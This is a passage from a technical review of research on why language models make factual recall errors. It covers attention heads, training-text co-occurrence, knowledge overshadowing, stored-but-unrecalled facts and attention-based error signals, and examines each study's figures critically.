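| 7 billion parameters, prizes | 5 | 14% | 39% |
| 7 billion parameters, films | 5 | 47% | 78% |
| 13 billion parameters, prizes | 20 | 5% | 24% |
| 13 billion parameters, films | 15 | 24% | 59% |

Restraining randomly chosen heads in the smaller model left accuracy on the film questions at 46%. Restraining heads found with the prize questions gave about 77%, almost as high as restraining heads found with the film questions themselves. In the larger model, the heads transferred less well, even between wordings of the film questions. Yuan and colleagues report that heads found with one wording averaged 50% accuracy over all four, and heads found with another averaged 45%, compared with 59% when they chose heads separately for each wording.

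These results support the claim that heads cause errors, but the errors are of a different kind from the Chicago one. The false answer comes from the question, and the heads act on the tokens where it appears, in layers before most extraction takes place. They interfere with recall, and needn't extract any attribute from the subject to do so. Restraining them left many errors, especially on the prize questions. For the larger model, a method that shifts the whole internal state without singling out any heads also reached 24% on the prize questions. So these heads are one place to correct such errors, but perhaps not the only one.

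The scoring rule also makes the figures harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it contains the true object, so an answer that explains the photoelectric effect without mentioning a year would count as a hallucination. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model correcting the user more often rather than recalling more.

Heads at the last position can also influence which source of information the model follows. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studies vision-language models shown images that contradict what they have learned. The researchers found heads that favoured stored facts and heads that favoured the image, then strengthened one group's attention and weakened the other's. In LLaVA-NeXT, this raised factual accuracy to 74% or lowered it to 16%. They made the same change to 100 random heads as a control. This is good evidence that heads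 can determine whether the model follows a stored fact or something in the input. A choice between two stored facts about one person, such as Honolulu and Chicago, might work differently.

### A model without attention

If attention heads were the main source of factual errors, a model without them should make fewer. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output* by comparing Pythia, which has attention heads, with Mamba, which instead reads text in order and carries information forward in a running state. They matched five pairs of models of similar size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

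Sadi and colleagues gave the largest pair of models 200 questions from SimpleQA, which consists of short, mostly obscure factual questions. Each model answered 3 correctly, and both made a factual error on the same 182. They take this as a sign that removing attention doesn't change failure on obscure facts, but they acknowledge that both models score close to zero and that the test could miss a smaller role for attention.

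The models' low accuracy is a serious limit here. A model can only fail to extract a fact it has stored, and models that get 1.5% of the questions right probably never stored most of the answers. In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues took 111 wrong answers to SimpleQA questions from three larger, instruction-tuned models and asked for each fact again on its own. The models got 2 right. This test's results would look much the same even if the heads caused half of all errors about well-known people.

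Sadi and colleagues made a better comparison in another experiment, although it wasn't the one used to judge recall. They asked every model for 111 easier facts, such as capitals and who wrote famous books, with no other text to consult. Mamba did better in all five pairs. At 2.8 billion parameters it got 103 right and Pythia got 95, and at 1.4 billion Mamba got 105 and Pythia got 83. This could mean that attention makes recall less reliable, but the scores are too erratic to support that. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia got only 27 right, while a Pythia less than half its size got 41, so the result probably depends heavily on how each model handled the prompt.

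In the main experiment, Sadi and colleagues put a false statement of each fact into a longer text and asked the models to answer from that text. The largest Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items and the largest Mamba on 566. The gap was much wider at 1.4 billion parameters, where Pythia repeated it on 648 items and Mamba on 186. The gap remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models knew. The Mamba models kept their own answer more often even though they could usually read a planted fact when it was their only source.

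These models were following the prompt when they repeated the text, so the result is more informative about instruction following than about recall. It still agrees with the Llama-2 and LLaVA-NeXT results, in which attention is involved when wrong information in the input overrides a stored fact. Sadi and colleagues note that the two families differ in more than attention, so they attribute the effect to the architecture as a whole.

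Mamba also has to carry information about a subject forward to the end of the prompt, so it could answer Chicago instead of Honolulu even though it has no attention heads. Equal scores for Mamba and transformers, even on facts stored in both, would not show that extraction had worked in either.

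## Does co-occurrence in the training text decide which wrong attribute comes out?

Raw co-occurrence counts in the training text probably can't fully explain why the wrong answer in the Obama error is Chicago rather than another city where he lived, such as Jakarta or Washington. The simplest explanation is that the text mentions Obama with Chicago more often than with Honolulu, and the model gives the city it has seen with him most. But by that rule, the answer might well be Washington.

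### Counting shared documents

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models from 2021, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so Kang and Choi could count how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. They took facts about 41 relations from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements, and counted the documents containing both the subject and each possible answer. To illustrate how co-occurrence could mislead a model, their slides use an invented example in which a model names Hillary instead of Michelle as Obama's wife.

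The models did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear in the same document. Larger models and fine-tuned models did better overall, but the gap between common and rare facts remained. Kang and Choi saw the same gap in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the Pile as a stand-in for their training text. They list five of GPT-J's errors, with the number of documents in which each answer appears alongside the subject.

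| Fact asked for | GPT-J's answer | Documents shared | Right answer | Documents shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | London | 246 | Detroit | 19 |
| Place of Yutaka Abe's death | Tokyo | 43 | Kyoto | 14 |
| Country where *La Promesse* was made | France | 3,420 | Belgium | 87 |
| Country that contains Were Ilu | Israel | 254 | Ethiopia | 129 |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Google | 5,167 | Nokia | 1,744 |

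Only 38% of GPT-J's errors fit this pattern, in which the wrong answer shares more documents with the subject than the right answer does. The share was 0% where the right answer was most prominent among the words that appear with the subject, and 95% where it was least prominent. Much of that spread follows from the definition, because no word can share more documents with the subject than a right answer that already ranks first, and almost any word can share more than one that never appears with the subject. The 38% also needs to be compared with chance, because names such as Google, France and London appear in many documents whatever the subject, so a model that guessed famous names would produce some of these errors too.

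The comparison also involves only two words at a time. London appears in more documents with Tim Mitchell than Detroit does, but another city might appear in even more. To show that co-occurrence decides which wrong answer the model gives, a study would have to rank all the plausible wrong answers by co-occurrence and check how often the model gives the top one.

Kang and Choi measured how often co-occurrence counts alone give the right answer. For each question, they considered only the answers that the relation allows and picked the one that shared the most documents with the subject. This was right for about 60% of the facts, about as many as GPT-J got. Co-occurrence therefore usually favours the right answer, which would explain why a model learns to depend on it.

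The counting method also resembles the additive account of recall. If relation heads raised every city equally, and subject heads raised each city according to how often it appears with Obama, the model would give the same answer as the counts. This is only an inference, since Kang and Choi didn't look at the models' internal vectors.

Such counts are rough. A count for "Tim Mitchell", for example, probably mixes several people. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the mentions of people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia with the entity each one refers to, so that Buffalo the city and Buffalo the football team count separately. When they searched by exact name instead of these labels, the share of top-ranked passages that were about the right entity fell to 84%, and when they ignored capital letters and included nicknames, it fell to 27%.

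Gottesman and colleagues then trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on this text. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than Wikipedia page views. This supports Kang and Choi's account of when a model recalls a fact, but it doesn't show which wrong answer the model gives when it fails.

### Knowledge overshadowing

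Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, start from the prompt. Suppose it contains two conditions, A and B. They say that A overshadows B when

$$p(y \mid AB) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

so the model answers much as it would if B were missing. In the Obama prompt, A could be his name together with the word "city", and B the word "born". A model that responded only to A would name the city it associates most with Obama, perhaps Chicago. If the name were the overshadowed part instead, the model would give a common birthplace, such as New York. Both errors meet the definition, but only the first gives another fact about Obama.

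Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in OLMo-7B, an open model with a public training corpus, Dolma. They asked the model for people who met two conditions, then counted how often Dolma mentions that combination and its more common counterpart. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model named Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma and none of female ones. When they asked who was *not* the theoretical physicist known for relativity, the model answered Einstein. The counts were much closer in this case, at 11,365 for the affirmative form and 7,265 for the negated one.

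All five prompts in the test have unbalanced counts, so the test can't show that the imbalance caused the errors. The model listed a journalist among the AI scientists and an actress among the scientists, so it sometimes ignored the profession, although Zhang and colleagues say that it met the profession condition and ignored the other condition each time. Their description of the test also reverses the labels in their definition and calls the ignored condition A.

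Their fine-tuning experiments are much stronger evidence, because they controlled how often each kind of fact appeared. They trained models on groups of invented facts. In one group from the later version of this work, the answer is Dubai for five events and Istanbul for a sixth. They then asked about the rare event and measured how often the model gave the common answer, divided by how often it gave that answer when that answer was correct. The table shows this relative error rate, in per cent, for several ratios of common to rare facts.

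| Model and question | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, when an event happened | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Mistral-7B, when an event happened | 36.6 | 43.0 | 55.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-J, where an event happened | 28.8 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-410M, where an event happened | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

The rate rose with the ratio for every model, so the frequency of facts in training can cause wrong answers. But "Dubai" is the usual answer to that form of question, like Paris in the invented Obama example, and not another fact about the sixth event. A test closer to the Chicago error would give each subject several attributes and vary how often the text mentions each one.

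### The log-linear law

The same group turned these results into a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, where they could control every count. They found that the relative error rate $R$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

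$P$ is relative popularity, the number of common facts divided by the number of rare ones. $S$ is the model's size. $L$ is relative length, the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare fact. If each word is one token, "Barack Obama was born in the city of" has eight tokens, and if "born" is the only distinguishing word, $L$ is 8. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Doubling $P$ always adds $\alpha\log 2$ to the error rate.

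They tested the law by using lines fitted to the random sequences to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on sentences about invented facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points if the actual rate were 50%.

That is a good fit for so simple a formula, but it can hold only over a limited range, because a straight line eventually passes 100%. The team's 2024 figures also don't follow it closely. Under the law, each doubling of the ratio should add the same number of points. In Llama-2-7B, going from 25:1 to 50:1 added 8.4 points, and going from 50:1 to 100:1 added 11.7. In Mistral-7B, the same two steps added 12.2 and 4.2. Model size also seems to have a weak effect within a single family. In the 2024 experiments with random sequences, the average rate was 77.3% for the 160-million-parameter Pythia and 82.1% for the 2.8-billion-parameter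 one.

Zhang and colleagues note that measuring the popularity of facts in natural text remains an open problem, so $P$ is still unknown for real people. They show a few examples from newer models, but these vary only the length of the prompt or consist of single answers. When they told GPT-4o briefly that a dead cat was in Schrödinger's box, it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%, but it answered 50% when the dead cat was mentioned within a longer description of the experiment.

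Their method for reducing the errors gives some evidence about what the model retains. They find the overshadowed words, remove them from the prompt $X$ to make a shorter prompt $X'$, and score each answer by

$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full Obama prompt gives Chicago 71% and Honolulu 26%, and that removing "born" changes these to 60% and 5%. Chicago's probability is 1.2 times as high with the word as without it, while Honolulu's is 5.2 times as high, so the method selects Honolulu. On the team's questions about when events happened, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 41.4% to 65.0%. It can work only if the overshadowed words still have some effect, because otherwise each answer would have the same probability with and without them, and comparing the two would not favor any answer.

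### What heads do as overshadowing fades

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their data again consisted of random tokens. In each group, several common statements shared four opening tokens and an answer but had different fifth tokens. One rare statement had the same opening, its own fifth token and a different answer. A model had to use the fifth token to give the rare answer.

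Early in training, the models often gave the common answer to nearly 100% of the rare prompts. This rate later fell to zero. Overshadowing began sooner in larger models and at higher ratios, but it also ended sooner. This complicates the law, under which size and popularity both raise the error rate. Measuring the same models early and late in training could lead to opposite conclusions about these effects.

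Huang and colleagues attribute part of the faster recovery to how they built the data. They kept the total token count fixed, so models trained at higher ratios had fewer rare facts to memorise. With six tokens per statement, 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 rare facts at 5:1 and about 4,300 at 100:1.

They also suggest that the rise and fall happens because common statements account for most of the loss at first, so training improves those. Once the model has learned them, rare statements make up much of the remaining loss, and training starts to improve those. Huang and colleagues think that very large models may stop training before recovering, because their data contains so many different rare facts. They did not test this on a large model's training run.

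To see what the heads were doing, they built circuits at different points in training, using a method similar to Yao and colleagues'. They compared a rare prompt with a common one and kept the connections that most affected the choice between the two answers. Then they looked for heads that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the fifth token, which is more than an equal share in a five-token prompt. These heads appeared in the circuit as overshadowing faded, and some disappeared when overshadowing grew.

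Huang and colleagues followed one such head, in layer 5, in detail. It attended strongly to the fifth token and passed information to the MLP in the same layer. The right answer also overtook the common one in that layer. They report that the head kept raising the right answer's logit and slowed the growth of the wrong answer's.

In these models, overshadowing seems to occur when too few heads read the token that identifies the rare fact. This differs from subject heads misfiring in Pythia-2.8b, but the two could occur together. If the heads that read "born" contributed too little, the subject heads' support for Chicago would have more effect on the answer.

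The finding is somewhat unsurprising, however, because the two prompts differ only at the fifth token, so a circuit built to capture their difference will tend to include heads that read that token. The heads changed at the same time as the error rate, but this doesn't establish that they caused the error rate to change.

Huang and colleagues came closer to an intervention when they fine-tuned Pythia-410M on invented facts and ran only the circuit on prompts that the full model got wrong. In one case, the logit of the right answer went from 0.75 behind the wrong one to 2.49 ahead. But for each prompt, they chose the number of connections that gave the right answer the largest lead, so some of the improvement could come from the search itself.

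### Middle layers and lower layers

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models store word co-occurrence and facts in different places. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 and Gemma on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One version of the training text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The other implied it, for example by giving the colours of several cities and then the colour of Andoria's capital. In the second version, Copperton appears with Andoria no more often than the other cities do.

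They tested what the models had learned by comparing the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After training on the direct statements, the two probabilities were nearly equal, although the models gave Copperton a much higher probability than other cities. After training on the indirect text, the models gave Copperton a much higher probability in the positive sentence than in the negated one. The table shows LLaMA 3 8B's results on questions about the new facts.

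| Training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Question combining two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect text | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

To find where the model stored the knowledge, Zhang, Li and Wu reset progressively more of the fine-tuned layers to their earlier values, starting from one end of the network or the other. After training on direct statements, answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the layers after training on either kind of text. The researchers conclude that the middle layers hold co-occurrence statistics and the lowest third hold true factual associations.

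This is close to the division between enrichment in the early layers and extraction later on. But the experiment can't show that the heads in the middle layers copy whatever often appears with a subject, because resetting a layer changes both its attention heads and its MLP.

The division between layers isn't fixed, either. When Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned only the lowest layers on the direct statements, multiple-choice accuracy was 51.2%, no better than before. They think the model then stored the co-occurrence statistics in the lower layers instead. Resetting the upper layers and training again gave an accuracy of 71.3%.

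They also use "co-occurrence" differently from Kang and Choi, for data in which the word that appears with the subject is the right answer. The weakness they find is that the model can't reason with that answer or respond to "not". They didn't train on a subject that appears more often with a wrong attribute than with the right one, and they studied only fine-tuning, with two styles of text. The results therefore suggest how a model could learn to link Obama with Chicago without learning what the link is, but not how the link would affect its answer about where he was born.

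### From a corpus count to a head's output

Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement before a question the model could answer, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and varied how often the false answer appeared with the subject in the training text. The 1-billion-parameter model was more likely to give the false answer when that answer rarely appeared with the subject. This is the opposite of what we would expect if attributes that often appear with a subject tend to become wrong answers. The right answer's co-occurrence had a larger effect, and the model was less likely to give the false answer when the right answer often appeared with the subject.

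A simple co-occurrence rule would predict the opposite. A model may have learned enough about France and Rome to represent that Rome is not France's capital, which would count against the false statement. The prompt also supplied the false answer, so the result may not apply to errors the model makes without such a prompt.

None of these studies connects how often a subject and a word appear together in a corpus to what a particular head writes. Kang and Choi counted these co-occurrences but did not measure heads. Huang and colleagues studied heads, but their random tokens include no people with several attributes. Yu and colleagues measured association strengths from the model's input vectors, not from its training text. GPT-J would be a natural model in which to look for the connection, because Chughtai and colleagues have found subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads in it, and Kang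 and Choi have counted co-occurrences in its training text.

Even if a head's output closely matched the co-occurrence counts, the match wouldn't show whether the head itself stores the association. If a head writes Chicago strongly when it reads "Obama", the early MLPs may have put so much Chicago into the vector for "Obama" that any head reading it would do the same. The association could also be in the head's own matrices, as with the link between iPod and Apple in GPT-2 XL. Frequent co-occurrence in the training text could produce either.

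## How large a share of factual errors are extraction failures?

Relevant estimates range from about 11% to nearly 90% of a model's errors, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Yu and colleagues looked for the right answer at the subject's token. Cheang and colleagues measured how much a wrong answer depended on the subject. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested much stronger models but looked only at their answers.

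### The 1% rule and luck

Yu and colleagues count an error as an extraction failure if the right answer is among the top 1% of tokens in the MLP outputs at the subject. By this rule, extraction failures made up 77.9% of errors in Llama-2-7B-chat, 69.8% in Pythia-6.9B and 32.7% in GPT-J. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J lacks general knowledge more severely than the newer models. But GPT-J completed 26.6% of its queries correctly and Pythia only 24.8%, although the two sets of queries were not identical. GPT-J's share may instead be lower because its MLP outputs are harder to read with the logit lens.

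Some right answers will also pass by luck, because the rule takes the best rank from all the layers. Suppose that the right answer's rank in each layer were random and independent of its rank in the others. It would miss the top 1% of a given layer with probability 0.99, so its chance of passing in at least one of 32 layers would be

$$1-0.99^{32}\approx 27.5\%$$

On these assumptions, a model with GPT-J's 28 layers that had learned nothing about any subject would still seem to have extraction failures in 24.5% of its errors. GPT-J's 32.7% is only about 8 points higher.

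A rough correction is possible. Let $p$ be the observed share of errors that pass, $c$ the share that would pass by luck, and $f$ the share in which the MLPs really did retrieve the right answer. If all the errors in $f$ pass and the rest pass only by luck, then

$$p = f + (1-f)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

This gives about 70% for Llama-2, 58% for Pythia and 11% for GPT-J.

The correction depends on two assumptions, which probably bias it in opposite directions. Assuming that layers are independent overstates how many answers pass by luck, because MLPs in neighbouring layers receive similar vectors. An answer that misses the top 1% in layer 14 will probably miss it in layer 15 too. If an answer's rank were the same in every layer, only 1% of answers would pass by luck.

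Assuming random ranks probably understates how often right answers would pass by chance. The right answers are capitalised words, many of them common names of countries, cities and companies, and the MLPs may raise such words in the ranking for almost any subject. If a right answer had a 2% chance of passing in each layer instead of 1%, 48% would pass in at least one of 32 layers, and at 3%, 62% would. A Japanese surname might also raise Tokyo and Kyoto even if the model knew nothing about the person.

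Yu and colleagues could have measured this by applying the rule to wrong answers of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, but they report no such comparison. The rule can also miss extraction failures in which the lens ranks the right answer low. The 70% figure for Llama-2 could therefore be too high or too low.

### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 the same 12,293 questions. They classed an error as an associated hallucination if blocking attention to the subject changed the model's output by more than the average for its correct answers. Associated hallucinations made up 1,406 of LLaMA's 8,787 errors (16%) and 1,284 of Mistral's 8,939 (14%).

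This is a demanding threshold, since some correct answers must fall below their own average. A lower one would raise both percentages. The test also doesn't check whether the right answer was available. If a model answered Chicago because it had never learned where Obama was born, the error would count as associated even though it was an enrichment failure. An extraction failure that depended only moderately on the subject would count as unassociated. So the actual share of extraction failures could be higher or lower than 14% to 16%.

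The figures also depend heavily on who the questions are about. Cheang and colleagues grouped the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. The first three columns of figures below show how LLaMA handled all the questions in each group, and the last is calculated from them.

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
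| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

A data set with more famous people would therefore have produced a larger overall share. Cheang and colleagues point out that if people mostly ask about popular subjects, associated errors may be a substantial part of the errors they see.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. The researchers, from Google and the Technion, built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

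A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests. Both gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. In one, the model had to complete the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a question that replaced the unfinished sentence.

To test whether the model could recall the fact, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the entity that comes later in the passage, such as where Oasis first played, and two asked the reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model had to pass all four questions. In both tests, the model answered each question eight times, and more than half of the answers the researchers could grade had to be right.

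The tests covered 13 models with and without thinking (text a model generates before its final answer). The strongest models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, facts that the model had stored but failed to recall made up 26% of all the facts for Gemini-3-Pro and 34% for GPT-5. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

Recall failures thus make up most of what these models get wrong. With thinking, they account for about 87% of the facts that Gemini-3-Pro doesn't know, 75% for GPT-5 and 72% for GPT-5.2. But the knowledge test is harder to pass than the storage test, which makes recall failures look more common. If a model had an independent 85% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, it would pass at least one of the two storage tests 98% of the time and all four knowledge tests only 52% of the time. It would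 seem to have a serious recall problem even though the passage made no difference. Real results are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. The researchers made the knowledge test stricter on purpose, because one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while knowledge should not depend on how someone asks.

The Gemma 3 models range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters and show the effect of size. The last two columns are calculated from the published results for step-by-step prompting.

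| Parameters | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recall failures as a share of all failures | Stored facts not recalled, as a share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 85% | 13% | 13% | 91% |
| 4 billion | 57% | 29% | 34% | 67% |
| 12 billion | 35% | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| 27 billion | 23% | 32% | 58% | 41% |

Size does seem to help recall, although the researchers conclude that it increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can recall. The largest model recalls well over half of the facts it has stored, and the smallest recalls less than a tenth (last column). The third column supports the researchers' conclusion, since the larger models leave as many stored facts unrecalled as the 4-billion-parameter one does, but the larger models also store many more facts that are hard to recall.

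### Rare facts and reversed questions

In the strongest models, popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the first group and 84.6% from the second. By contrast, LLaMA-3-8B's errors about obscure people were almost all unassociated. Both results could hold if a small model hasn't learned much about obscure people and a large one has learned a lot that it can't easily recall.

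Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for all but one of the models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. When the larger models answered without thinking, 40% to 50% of their failures were on reversed questions alone, meaning they answered the direct question correctly in both wordings.

Those failures don't closely resemble the Chicago example. When someone asks which band first played at the Boardwalk, the subject is the club, and the model may never add Oasis to the club's vector. That would be an enrichment failure, even if Oasis's vector includes the Boardwalk.

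In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for the models than direct ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have learned the link in both directions. But the options include Oasis, so a model could instead check whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, which requires the link in only one direction.

In 104 comparisons between wordings, overall success rates did not differ significantly. This is compatible with Llama-2-7B-chat having answered many facts correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, because a model could succeed on different facts with each wording and still have the same total.

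### What thinking recovers

The models trained to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

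Thinking made the answers of models trained to think more consistently correct, so it can't help them mainly by producing more varied answers, one of which is more likely to be right. In three of the Gemma models, step-by-step prompting made at least one right answer more likely but made consistently right answers less common.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking helps partly because the model first generates related facts, which help it recall the answer. They also found that the final answer is more likely to be wrong when the model invents facts along the way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models by default don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that training can improve this. Some of the 11% to 12% that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 can't recall even with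 thinking may therefore be recoverable.

### Why a recall failure need not be a wrong extraction

A recall failure means only that a model gave the answer in one setting but not in another, and several faults could cause this. With the bare question, the early layers may not add the attribute to the subject's vector, while the passage, with a median length of 100 words, supplies other names and dates that help the model retrieve it. The final layers may also suppress an answer that was ahead in earlier layers. In neither case has an attention head copied the wrong attribute. The graders recorded only whether each answer was right, so the results don't show how many wrong answers were other facts about the same subject, as Chicago is for Obama. Recovery through thinking doesn't identify the fault either, because new text in the prompt could improve enrichment as well as extraction.

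Some answers are marked wrong even though the model recalled the fact. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards, as judged by exact match. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was in the wrong format or too wordy. When first shown four examples, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Strict scoring can therefore inflate the number of errors considerably, though format probably matters less in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, whose graders accepted differences in wording.

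Reading a model's internal states avoids some of these problems. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a model's output probabilities and its intermediate computations rank a right answer above a wrong one. Across three open models, the internal ranking was better by a relative average of 40%. For some questions, the internal ranking was perfect, yet the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts. But this method scores answers that the researchers supply, so it tests whether the model can recognise an answer rather than whether it added the answer to the subject's vector.

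Extraction failures should mostly be recall failures, since a head can extract only what the model has stored. For the strongest models, the recall share is therefore an upper limit on the extraction share, but only a rough one, because the passages may fail to bring out some stored facts. For models of 4 billion to 12 billion parameters, the three approaches give shares from about 11% to 78%, but they use different questions and models as well as different definitions.

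| Study | Estimated share of errors | What counts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2024 | 77.9%, 69.8%, 32.7% | The right answer is in the top 1% of tokens in some layer's MLP output at the subject | Llama-2-7B-chat, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| The same, corrected for luck | About 70%, 58%, 11% | As above, assuming random and independent ranks | The same three |
| Cheang and colleagues, 2025 | 16%, 14% | The wrong answer depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does | LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
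| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026 | 87%, 75%, 72% | The model has stored the fact but fails at least one of four questions, even with thinking | Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 |
| The same | 13%, 34%, 48%, 58% | As above, with step-by-step prompting | Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |

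## Does weak attention to the words that constrain the answer predict an error?

Researchers need to know the right answers to count extraction failures, but someone who asks a model where Obama was born usually doesn't know the answer. Any warning of an error therefore has to come from how the model processes the question. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) found one such signal in the base versions of Llama-2 (2023) with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The answer is more likely to be wrong when the last position of the prompt attends weakly to the words that constrain the answer, such as a person's name. This signal predicts errors fairly well in these models, but there is much less evidence that weak attention causes them.

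### A question as a set of constraints

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a factual question as a list of constraints:

$$\mathcal{C}=\{(C_1,V_1),\dots,(C_K,V_K)\}$$

Each $C_k$ contains the constraint tokens, which name an entity or condition that the answer must satisfy. Each $V_k$ is a verifier function that returns 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is a factual error if any verifier returns 0.

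The prompt "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in" has one constraint, whose tokens are "Michael Jordan". The verifier returns 1 only for 1963. The words asking for a year of birth are not constraint tokens and matter only for the verifier. For the Obama question, the constraint tokens would likewise be "Barack Obama", so the method would not measure how strongly the model attends to "born".

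A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints. *A Farewell to Arms* (1929) satisfies both. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1940) has the right author but the wrong date, and F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* (1925) has the right date but the wrong author. A right-or-wrong label would treat the last two answers as the same error.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also studied what makes a question hard. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of site links on its Wikidata page, which is more than 90 for Michael Jordan and fewer than 10 for the Israeli player Gur Shelef. All the models were more accurate about popular players, and the larger models did better on the less popular ones. Accuracy also fell when a question had fewer possible answers. For example, it is harder for a model to name a word with a given first and last letter when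 English has few such words.

### Weight and contribution

To measure how much a constraint token $c$ affects the last position $T$ through head $h$ of layer $\ell$, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take a single term of the attention sum given earlier, the contribution $a_{c,T}^{\ell,h}$. Its length, or norm, is the attention weight $A$ multiplied by the length of the vector that the head would copy:

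$$\|a_{c,T}^{\ell,h}\|=A_{c,T}^{\ell,h}\,\bigl\|\bigl(x_c^{\ell-1}W_V^{\ell,h}\bigr)W_O^{\ell,h}\bigr\|$$

A head with an attention weight of 0.6 on a token and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8, although it attends to the token much less. Neither the weight nor the size of the contribution shows what the head copies, since a head that writes Chicago could match one that writes Honolulu on both.

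When a constraint has several tokens, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the highest value among them. Most studies of recall use only the subject's last token, but that can fail for a name such as Kelly Oubre Jr., because Llama-2 7B attends mostly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

### Accuracy, confidence, popularity and size

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first examined questions about basketball players' years of birth. For each prompt, they added up the norms of the name's contributions over all layers. Accuracy rose with this total. They also compared the 25 answers a model gave the highest probability with the 25 it gave the lowest. The name contributed strongly in the first group and weakly in the second. They plot both patterns but give no correlation coefficient, so it's unclear how strong the relationship is.

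They fitted a linear model on half of a set of 4,022 players to predict each player's popularity from the attention weights of all the heads, then tested it on the other half. The predicted and actual popularity had a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three Llama-2 models. That correlation is for a fitted combination of many heads, so total attention may follow popularity less closely. The test also left out players with fewer than 15 site links, whom the models know least about, because the signal was less meaningful for them.

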